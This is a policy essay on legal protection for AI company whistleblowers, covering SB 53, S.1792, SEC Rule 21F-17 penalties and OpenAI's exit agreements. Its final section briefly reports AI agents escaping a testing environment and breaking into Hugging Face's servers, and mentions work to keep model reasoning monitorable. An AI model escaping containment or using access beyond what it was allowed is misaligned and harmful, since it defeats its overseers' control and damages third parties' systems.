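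Whether an NDA violates SB 53 depends largely on the meaning of "prevents". An NDA that forbids all disclosure to third parties seems to prevent a report to the Attorney General. A company could argue that it doesn't, since the law already overrides the NDA for such a report, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would make SB 53's ban almost meaningless. A company could more plausibly point to a sentence in the contract preserving the employee's rights under applicable law. The contract would then arguably comply with SB 53, even though the employee would learn nothing useful from that sentence.

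The ban also does less for old contracts than for new ones. SB 53 bars a developer from enforcing a 2023 NDA against a protected report, but does not expressly require the developer to rewrite the NDA or send a corrected copy. Employees who signed it have to rely on the yearly notice of rights to learn that they can still make such a report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates developers' safety frameworks and incident reports but appears to have no equivalent of SB 53's contract ban. AI staff in New York would rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects some reports of dangers that aren't illegal.

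In Illinois, SB 315 requires developers to tell workers about their whistleblower rights, but the state's most detailed rules on restrictive contract terms are in the Workplace Transparency Act, a 2020 law that applies to all kinds of employer. The Act lets workers speak truthfully about unlawful employment practices. It originally dealt with discrimination, harassment and retaliation, but since January 2026 an amended version has covered breaches of employment law more widely, including workplace safety rules. The amended version also stops employers from avoiding the Act by imposing another state's law on an Illinois employee's claim.

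Under the Act, a term that the employer imposes without bargaining is void to the extent that it stops people from speaking about unlawful employment practices. Such a restriction is valid only if the employer bargains for it, gives something in return, and writes certain exceptions into the contract. These include reporting crimes to officials, reporting unlawful practices to government agencies, and getting confidential legal advice.

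That method has an advantage over simply voiding a term, because employees can find the right in the document they are signing even if they don't know the Act exists. The employer has a reason to include the carve-out, since the restriction may fail without it.

Separation agreements that restrict discussion of unlawful practices must meet further conditions. The employer must pay separately for confidentiality, and the employee gets 21 days to consider the agreement and seven more to change their mind. OpenAI gave two departing employees seven days in total.

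Little of this would help someone who wants to warn the public about a model, because even a model that could help people attack hospitals is not an unlawful employment practice. The Act is more useful as an example of how to write a law than as protection for AI safety disclosures.

### What the federal bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. The bill's lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that many AI workers don't feel free to report problems they notice.

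The bill forbids employers to dismiss, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against people for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People may report these problems to a federal official or agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe can deal with the problem.

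LawAI considers the bill's coverage of dangers its most important feature because it fills a gap in existing law. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers need only act in good faith and don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill's text is slightly stricter because it requires the worker's belief to be reasonable, so a sincere but groundless fear would not qualify.

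The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. Courts have had decades to interpret it and, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, have not required an imminent catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), where a police chief had warned that too few officers were patrolling a parkway, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

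Those factors suit some AI risks better than others. If a test shows that a model about to be released can disable hospital computers, the harm is specific and could happen soon. A researcher who thinks the company's whole approach will eventually produce a system nobody can control may be describing a much worse danger, but would find it harder to call that danger specific. The standard also leaves out general complaints that a company neglects safety, unless the employee can connect them to a particular danger.

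The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the most disputed part of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete these words. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement and that courts could take years to settle its meaning. A worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to even a superficial response and argue that the worker had no protection.

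The bill's reasonable-belief test softens this objection, because a worker only has to show that it was reasonable to think the company's response was inadequate. The requirement also has some merit. Every powerful model carries some danger, and a company that finds a risk and deals with it properly has acted as it should. Without the requirement, an employee could report an already fixed problem to a regulator and still claim protection.

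But read literally, the bill might not protect a tester's first internal report. A tester who finds a danger in the morning and tells a manager that afternoon is reporting something the company has had no chance to respond to. On that reading, the bill would protect the tester only after the company had failed to respond adequately, even though companies should want these early reports. A court might avoid this result by reading the bill generously, but deleting the wording about the company's response would be safer. Congress could rely on the word "danger" to exclude problems a company has already fixed, since they no longer pose much danger.

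The bill's remedies are also poorly suited to how AI employees are paid. A worker who wins gets their job back, twice the lost back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary as back pay, doubling a year's salary would only replace about a year's normal pay. The bill also allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy", so a court could award lost equity, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled, so an employee deciding whether to report can't count on getting it.

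### A right that cannot be waived and a term that may not be written

S.1792 provides that its rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered" by any contract or condition of employment. Suppose an engineer has signed an NDA that forbids disclosing anything non-public to third parties, and reports a danger that the bill covers. If the company dismisses the engineer, it can't use the NDA as a defense, because the engineer could not sign away the protection.

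The bill doesn't forbid the company from offering that NDA. If the engineer reads it and says nothing, nobody has retaliated, so the engineer has no claim to bring. Gitau and colleagues make this criticism themselves, arguing that the rule helps people who know their rights and are willing to take a risk, but that the larger group stays silent because of what they think the contract forbids.

SB 53 goes further than a no-waiver rule, which leaves the contract's wording unchanged. It restricts what the company may put in a contract, as California's law on noncompetes now does. This matters because employees read contracts more often than statutes.

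| | A right that cannot be waived | A term that may not be written |
|---|---|---|
| Example | S.1792 | SB 53's contract ban |
| May the company offer an NDA that covers protected reports? | Yes | No |
| When does the rule first matter? | When the company acts against someone who reported | When the company drafts the contract |
| Who has to know the law for it to work? | The employee | The company's lawyers |

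The last row is the best reason to prefer a ban on writing the term. A few company lawyers are much easier to inform than thousands of employees, and they read new employment laws as part of their job. If they correct the form, that helps even employees who have never heard of SB 53. But the lawyers need a reason to correct it. Many employers in California kept using noncompetes when the worst likely result was that a court would ignore them. Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to also forbid terms that discourage reporting, modeled on a rule that the securities regulator enforces with penalties.

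A no-waiver rule still has some value before anyone reports, because an engineer who consults a lawyer would get a firmer answer than today, at least about reports that clearly meet the bill's tests. The rule also protects people against clauses that nobody thought to ban, since it applies to any contract wording. The two rules complement each other, and a statute could easily contain both.

### One disclosure under both laws

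In the earlier example, a company has lawfully released a model that can help people plan attacks on hospital computer systems, and a researcher sends the full test results to a federal agency in confidence. Suppose the researcher works in California, assesses dangerous capabilities for a living, and has signed a broad NDA.

The researcher passes SB 53's first test because assessing such risks is their job, and a federal agency is a permitted recipient. But the report's content probably doesn't qualify, even if many patients could die. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here a human attacker is using the model as an assistant. If so, the contract ban doesn't apply, and the researcher must again argue that public policy should override the NDA.

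S.1792 has no such limit. An attack on a hospital threatens public health, and the test results make the danger fairly specific. The dispute would be over whether the company responded appropriately. The company would say that it tested the model, published the results and made a considered decision, while the researcher would say that it should not have released the model anyway. If the researcher's view was reasonable, the bill would protect the report, and the NDA would be no defence to a claim of retaliation.

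The table shows that small changes to the facts can reverse the comparison. The S.1792 column describes what the bill would do if Congress passed it unchanged.

| Change to the case | SB 53 | S.1792 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| The model can attack hospitals by itself and could kill more than 50 people | Protected | Probably protected |
| The release breaks the company's published safety framework, but the danger is minor | Protected | Probably not protected |
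| The researcher is a product engineer or a contractor | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| The researcher works for an outside group that tests the model without pay from the company | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| The researcher gives the results to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

S.1792 does worse in the third row because it covers only breaches of federal law. A company that ignores its own safety framework breaks California law but may not break federal law. Gitau and colleagues recommend extending the bill to state laws on AI and adding state regulators to the list of recipients.

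They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, who may see that a company has reported its results selectively or has designed a test so that the model looks less capable than it is. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and many evaluators work for organisations that get access to a model through an unpaid partnership. The AI company can still end the partnership or threaten to enforce the confidentiality terms in the access agreement.

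### Where the federal proposals stand

S.1792 had made no visible progress a year after its introduction. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, in a record updated on 21 May 2026, lists only the bill's introduction and referral to the Senate's health, education and labour committee.

In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record on GovInfo for 24 June lists it as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate had received it but not yet considered it. It was one of more than 200 amendments submitted that day, and most such amendments never get a separate vote. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the protections.

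The third proposal is the whistleblower section of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much larger package that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June 2026. The section has the same no-waiver rule as S.1792, and much the same recipients and remedies. It defines an AI violation more narrowly, as a breach of federal law related to AI, and does not mention dangers.

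The draft may also cover dangers indirectly, because it protects disclosures covered by two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If courts applied that paragraph to private companies, an AI worker could rely on this familiar standard without having to show that the company had failed to respond. But Congress wrote the paragraph for government employees, and a company would argue that it does not apply to anyone else. Mentioning dangers explicitly in the draft would avoid the dispute.

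The draft could also weaken state protections. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) explains that this would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Generally applicable laws would be exempt, so California's section 1102.5 and the Illinois Workplace Transparency Act should still apply.

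SB 53's contract ban is harder to classify. California could defend it as an employment rule that does not regulate how anyone develops a model. A company would answer that the ban applies only to AI developers and is part of a law about AI safety. If the company won, Californian safety researchers would lose the restriction on what their contracts may say, but would gain a right that their contracts can't waive. More people would be protected, but contracts could again include wording that discourages them from using that protection.

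Other proposals raise the same problem or leave it open. A narrower House bill from July takes audits and transparency reports from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether either proposal helps whistleblowers would depend on what replaces the state rules.

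### Would overriding NDAs expose secrets?

The main objection to all these laws is that companies have good reasons for secrecy. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor could copy it from a single document. Some test results could help people build weapons or attack computer systems. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, which argues for stronger protection than SB 53 gives, accepts that legislators must balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets.

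Supporters can reply that a law may override an NDA for disclosures to some recipients and leave it in place for all others, as both SB 53 and S.1792 do. Sending a test result to the Attorney General does not give it to a competitor, and government agencies already handle confidential tax records, drug formulas and military designs. Companies also share unreleased models with outside evaluators under written agreements, so they evidently think controlled disclosure can be safe.

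The reply is convincing for agencies that keep what they receive confidential. SB 53 supports that confidentiality by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public records law. S.1792 has no rule of its own on how recipients must treat the information, though existing law protects some confidential business information that agencies hold. The bill also lets workers go to any member of Congress, who could repeat the information in a speech. Congress could reduce the risk by asking workers to send sensitive technical detail only to offices equipped to protect it.

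S.1792 also leaves a gap for workers. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The federal trade secrets immunity applies to reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not cover a report about a danger that doesn't break the law. A company could argue that revealing a trade secret in such a report was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A sentence extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects would close this gap.

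Limiting protection to official channels leaves out people whose reports get no response. The researcher in the hospital example could wait months for an agency to reply and still have no right under either law to tell anyone else. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. Their proposal resembles the English rules on going to journalists, but omits the final requirement that the disclosure be reasonable in all the circumstances.

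The secrecy objection is much stronger here, because nobody can take back a published method for attacking hospitals. The employee might also be wrong about the danger, or about whether an agency was quietly investigating. A narrower rule could let people publish that a test found a serious danger, but not the technical detail needed to exploit it. Even that could point attackers towards a weakness, so the employee would need to take care over what to include.

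The objection does not apply to public criticism that reveals nothing confidential, because allowing it would expose no trade secrets or dangerous methods. A non-disparagement clause can still forbid such criticism. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 would void the clause for public criticism, because both protect reports only to particular recipients, who do not include the public. Neither would have stopped OpenAI from asking departing staff never to criticise it in public.

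## Would it work better to penalise employers for using the terms?

An employer risks little by using an unenforceable term if the only consequence is that a court won't enforce it. An anti-impediment rule makes it an offence to use a term that hinders reporting, even if the employer never enforces it. Officials can act as soon as they see the contract, without waiting for an employee to break it.

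The main model is Rule 21F-17 in American securities law, in force since August 2011. It has led companies to rewrite their contracts, and at least one did so before officials contacted it. It is much less clear whether the rule has led to more reports.

### How Rule 21F-17 works

Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, about a possible breach of securities law. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives the example of enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement, except for agreements that protect a lawyer's work for a client.

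The SEC counts putting a term in a contract as an action, so it doesn't have to show that the employer threatened anyone or that anyone kept quiet. This is sensible, because the people a term silences most completely never contact the SEC. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC penalised the shoe retailer while stating that it knew of no employee who had declined to report because of the term.

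A term can break the rule without forbidding reports outright. Some employment contracts let staff give confidential information to an agency only if a law or court order requires it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (2024). An employee can answer a subpoena under such a term but can't volunteer information. Other contracts require departing staff to declare that they have not complained to any agency in order to get severance pay. Someone who has complained must lie, reveal the complaint or give up the money. Foot Locker's agreements allowed reports to the SEC but made staff give up any financial award for reporting.

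Adding a carve-out doesn't always help. The hedge fund manager Two Sigma made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaints, with a carve-out saying they remained free to file them. According to the National Law Review, the SEC decided that the carve-out didn't fix the problem because it covered only future complaints, while the declaration was about past ones.

An AI company can't avoid the rule just by staying private. D. E. Shaw, which paid one of the largest penalties, is a private partnership, although the SEC also regulates it as an investment adviser. *SEC Continues Increased Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection Rule* (Schweller, 2023) mentions another case, against the privately held company Monolith. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Bishop questions whether the SEC's power extends to everyone. No court has ruled on this,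 because every company the SEC has charged under the rule has settled.

The rule is limited more by which reports it covers. It protects an engineer who tells the SEC that the company lied to investors about a safety test, but not one who warns that a model is dangerous when the company has described it honestly, or one who goes to another agency or a newspaper. A company could therefore comply by exempting only reports to the SEC from its contract terms. Some companies have gone further. D. E. Shaw's new contracts allow employees to report possible violations to any government agency, though even that wording doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

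### The main cases

| Company | What the term did | Penalty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter outside without the legal department's approval | $130,000 | KBR added wording that allows reports to federal agencies without approval |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Barred staff from volunteering confidential information, and made many leavers declare that they had filed no complaints | $10 million | It revised its contracts and wrote to former staff |
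| J.P. Morgan, 2024 | Let clients who received a settlement answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million | The SEC's announcement mentions no repair |
| Acadia Healthcare, 2024 | Made staff give up awards or, in some agreements, the right to complain at all | $1.386 million | It agreed to revise its agreements |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | Made leavers give up awards | $148,000 | It had removed the term by June 2024 |

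KBR, an engineering company, was the first to be penalised for the wording of a confidentiality agreement, according to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). The SEC found no apparent instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting.

The D. E. Shaw case is the closest parallel to OpenAI's exit papers. As the SEC describes in *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), about 400 departing employees had to sign the declaration to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Some who left voluntarily and didn't sign would have had to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it. In this case the SEC did know of a former employee whom the confidentiality terms had at first discouraged from talking to its staff. The penalty was more than twenty times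 the previous record, according to the whistleblower lawyer Benjamin Calitri in *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*.

The J.P. Morgan penalty was even larger, but it concerned clients rather than staff. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that the firm had asked hundreds of clients to sign confidential releases when it paid them more than $1,000 to settle a dispute.

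The SEC settled with seven companies on one day in September 2024. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1.386 million for Acadia, as listed in KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. All seven agreed to revise their contracts, according to Proskauer's *SEC Announces Slew of Enforcement Actions Regarding Whistleblower Protection Rule*.

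The law firm BCLP infers in *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* that the SEC based these penalties on the number of agreements and the kind of term. The amounts support this, as Acadia paid exactly $9,000 for each of its 154 offending agreements and Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each of its 148 or so. Foot Locker's rate may have been lower because its term was milder than Acadia's worst ones and it had begun to remove the term before the SEC contacted it.

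Suppose a company has 200 such agreements and thinks it has a 2% chance of facing a case. The expected penalty is $4,000 at Foot Locker's rate and $36,000 at Acadia's. Either amount might justify paying a lawyer to correct a form that someone copied without thinking, but it wouldn't deter a company that believed its employees' silence was worth millions.

### Enforcement since 2025

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting, including a record 11 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). In January 2025 two related investment advisers agreed to pay $90 million. But according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Announces Settlement With Investment Advisory Firm For Allegedly Breaching Fiduciary Duties*, that penalty also covered their failure to fix known weaknesses in their investment models, so it is weak evidence of how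 much an employer would pay for the contract terms alone.

The SEC then changed leadership. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes new priorities, dismissed cases and a smaller workforce. In May 2026, the SEC brought its first case under the rule since Paul Atkins became chair, against Foot Locker. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes the case as a sign of continuity. One case with a small penalty shows that the SEC has not abandoned the rule, but it is weak evidence that the SEC will enforce the rule as often as it did in 2024.

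### Do the cases affect anyone else?

The best evidence that penalties change other companies' behaviour comes from D. E. Shaw. Between June 2016 and January 2017, the SEC brought ten cases under the rule. In March 2017, in response to cases of this kind, D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that no agreement stopped them from reporting possible violations to regulators. It put similar wording in its policies and made staff acknowledge some of those policies every year.

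However, D. E. Shaw didn't correct its employment contracts until 2019, and it kept using the old declaration for departing staff until 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. Its lawyers knew about the rule and chose the easiest response. An employee who left in 2020 would have read a policy that allowed reports and then signed a declaration that they had made none.

Many other companies seem not to have responded. Acadia was still using its terms in 2023, after the SEC had been publicising these cases for years. Foot Locker, however, started removing its waiver without a call from the SEC, two months after the J.P. Morgan penalty. That timing suggests deterrence, but the order gives no reason for the change.

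The number of tips is harder to interpret because two people send the SEC thousands each year. Without theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from the same two people. That leaves about 15,000, a rise of more than a third in the year after the record number of cases.

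The penalties may have contributed to this, but so could other market events that year. More than half of the tips alleged market manipulation or fraudulent offerings, which investors can report without having worked for the company. Only 11% concerned corporate disclosures and finances, where an insider's knowledge would matter most. The report doesn't include a count of tips from current and former employees, which would be a much better test of the penalties' effect.

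In 2023, competition staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, announced that contract terms impeding the agency's investigations are unenforceable, but GAO lists no FTC action against such terms. FTC officials told GAO that some people have refused to cooperate, or limited what they would say, because of an NDA. Others agreed to talk but warned the company under investigation first, which gave it time to prepare its answers. These accounts are some of the most direct evidence that NDAs still keep information from an agency that considers them unenforceable. They also suggest that announcing that a term is invalid isn't enough, though they don't show that the SEC's penalties work better, because GAO has no comparable figures for the two agencies.

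The Occupational Safety and Health Administration gets employers to correct contracts without fining them. When a worker and an employer settle a retaliation complaint, the agency refuses to close its investigation unless the settlement leaves the worker free to report to the government. The employer wants the case closed, so it has a reason to fix the wording immediately. This applies only to workers who have already complained.

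### State penalties for void noncompetes

Several states now penalise employers for noncompetes they could once use without risk. California's SB 699, in force since January 2024, makes it a civil violation to enter into a void noncompete or try to enforce one. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for an injunction and their actual losses, and the employer pays their legal fees if they win.

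In Washington, an employer whose noncompete breaks state law owes the worker $5,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. It owes the same even if a court narrows the clause and enforces the rest. This removes much of the advantage that blue-pencilling gives to employers who overreach. Colorado also has a $5,000 penalty for each worker, but a court can reduce it if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think the clause was lawful.

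For NDAs, a fixed penalty would work much better than California's approach of compensating workers for their actual losses. A worker who turned down a better job because of a void noncompete can calculate the loss, but an engineer who didn't warn a regulator because of a void NDA has usually lost no money, so a court would have little to award.

These laws also rely heavily on workers to sue, and a worker who thinks the clause is valid won't. The SEC can bring a case without waiting for a worker to sue. But a worker's right to sue survives a change of leadership at an agency. A law on AI companies could allow both agency enforcement and lawsuits by workers.

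### What AIWI proposes

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using an NDA against a protected report, but they could still ask staff to sign one. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a partner organisation, proposed adding a clause modelled on Rule 21F-17. The clause would forbid employers to impose, maintain, enforce or threaten to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report.

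The word "maintain" means the clause would cover old contracts, so a company would have to correct those as well as the form it gives new recruits. "Reasonably be understood" makes the test how an employee would read the term, so a company could no longer defend a frightening NDA by arguing that it was never enforceable. Unlike Rule 21F-17, the clause would cover many serious dangers that break no law, because it would protect whatever the bill protects.

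They also propose fines of up to $10,000 for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations, for each violation. They drafted these to punish retaliation, so Congress would have to make clear that the fines also apply to contract terms.

| Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foot Locker, 2026 | $148,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan, 2024 | $18 million |
| Proposed maximum for a company with $5 billion in revenue | $50 million |
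| Proposed maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, on 2024 revenue of about $350 billion | $3.5 billion |

Alphabet's maximum fine for a single violation would be nearly 200 times the J.P. Morgan penalty. If every signed contract counted as a separate violation, 148 contracts would expose a company to fines of more than a year's revenue. No agency would impose that, and a court would probably not allow it. Congress could avoid the problem by treating each standard form as one violation, or by capping the total. Companies have so far settled, but one facing billions in fines would have a strong reason to fight in court. That might finally produce a ruling on what counts as impeding a report, but the first case could take years.

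A more modest proposal from Gitau and colleagues is to state in the bill that its double back pay includes equity. They cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. For an engineer paid $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, the change would raise the award for a year out of work from roughly $557,000 to $1.1 million. The increase could matter a lot to the engineer, but both sums are trivial to a company that spends billions on stock pay, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the fine.

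They would also have courts presume that any penalty within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company proves otherwise. This would help someone the company fires the following week. It would help less with share sales, because the next one may be more than 90 days away.

### The case against penalties

Companies can break an anti-impediment rule by accident. Foot Locker began removing its waiver in March 2024 but missed some templates, and the SEC fined it two years later. Pillsbury notes that the SEC knew of nobody who had declined to report. In *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, Jenner & Block warns that staff who are only trying to get a complete release of claims can unintentionally create liability.

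This is a good argument for keeping penalties small in such cases, but not for removing them. A departing employee reads the same words whether the company chose them carefully or copied them from an old form. If the law penalised only deliberate use, companies would have a reason not to check their forms. Legislators could instead protect any company that uses model wording published by the state, and give companies a few months to correct old forms before fines begin. Colorado's allowance for good faith is another option.

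Agencies also might not act. Of the four that GAO examined, only the SEC takes action against restrictive NDAs, and it brought an average of fewer than three impeding cases a year in the rule's first 13 years. Gitau and colleagues would give the power to fine AI companies to the Secretary of Labor, whose department has no record of bringing such cases. Secrecy makes enforcement harder still, because officials can't penalise terms they haven't seen, and OpenAI's exit agreement forbade people to mention that it existed. If companies had to file their standard employment and exit agreements with the agency every year, that would solve the secrecy problem at little cost, without requiring any employee to come forward.

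Companies may replace explicit terms with vaguer ones, and this is the objection I find hardest to answer. A lawyer could delete the ban on contacting agencies and leave a duty to protect "sensitive" information, or a policy that managers will consider "loyalty" when they allocate equity. The specialists GAO interviewed said that unclear NDAs deter people too. A test based on how employees would reasonably read a term can catch some vague wording. For example, the SEC penalised D. E. Shaw, whose contracts covered any information that could be "deleterious" to the firm. But if a manager merely remarks that critics tend to get left out of share sales, regulators have no document to inspect. There is no good evidence yet on how often companies respond this way.

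### What companies can do without a new law

A company can release people from its own terms immediately, and the release can cover things that no American proposal would force it to allow, such as public criticism that reveals no secrets. The field experiment gives some reason to think that releasing people works, because recruiters were more likely to apply for a competitor's job once the first firm had released them.

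The release should be a signed letter to each person. In California, a written release is binding even if the company gets nothing in return. In England, it generally has to be a deed, a more formal document, unless the employee gives something in return. A verbal assurance like the one Google gave its UK staff is easier to withdraw or dispute. The letter should name the terms it cancels, cover mutual agreements if the former employee wants, and bind any company that later buys the business.

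Even large employers can reach their former staff. Holland & Knight (2023) describe a company that revised its severance agreements after SEC enforcement staff contacted it, and agreed to pay a $375,000 penalty. The revisions covered 300 separation templates used in 54 countries. The company also contacted former employees who had signed in 2021 and 2022, and more than 100,000 employees certified that they understood they could talk to any agency without its approval. An AI company with a few thousand current and former staff would find this much easier.

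Letters to former staff don't correct the contracts of current employees. In 2019, D. E. Shaw had substantially all of its staff, more than 750 people by 2023, sign new agreements within about six months. It could have done this in 2017 instead of sending an email. Replacing the contract is better for an employee who has a concern years later and checks the contract at home, but no longer has the email.

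Ensuring that speaking out can't affect a person's equity is the most valuable step for people with large shareholdings, and probably the one companies will resist most. A promise not to cancel vested equity isn't enough if managers can still choose who sells. The equity documents would have to give current and former staff the same access to share sales, and forbid the company from considering anything a person has said. They could make an exception for anyone a court has found to have stolen trade secrets.

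In the worked example with invented numbers, the employee with $2 million in shares faced an expected cost of $425,000, of which $400,000 came from a 20% chance of a blocked sale. If a binding promise of equal access cut that chance to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $125,000. Cancelling only the non-disparagement clause could save at most $25,000.

Companies have reasons to hold back. A buyer may want to limit how many people can sell, though a company could handle that by cutting everyone's allocation in the same proportion. Lawyers also dislike giving up a power they might need in some extreme case. Employees can't tell in advance which cases managers will consider extreme, so the company should write that exception carefully.

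## How much silence would remain without these terms?

Much of the silence would probably remain, because a company doesn't need an unenforceable clause to punish someone for talking. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Companies are allowed to have such rules, and in most of the United States they can dismiss people without giving a reason, so voiding every non-disparagement clause and overbroad NDA would not have saved the researchers' jobs.

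### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

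On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about security concerns over the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October.

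In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything to The Information and say they had no reason to. They had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and they say the article undermined that work.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation at the time, and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He says OpenAI told him in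 his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

The complaint against Wang was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three say these reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

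OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns.

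But OpenAI has not said publicly what each of them did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing specific reasons. An employer can have good reasons to withhold details, such as its former employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit or the sensitivity of the information itself. Outsiders are left comparing three detailed explanations from former employees with a vague one from the company, and both sides are defending their reputations.

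The messages themselves would be the most useful evidence, together with OpenAI's policies at the time the researchers sent them. Some of the messages may no longer exist. Someone leaking secrets would want messages to disappear, but many people in sensitive jobs routinely set theirs to do so. The researchers' explanation would become more likely if colleagues who never criticised OpenAI had shared as much with outsiders and kept their jobs.

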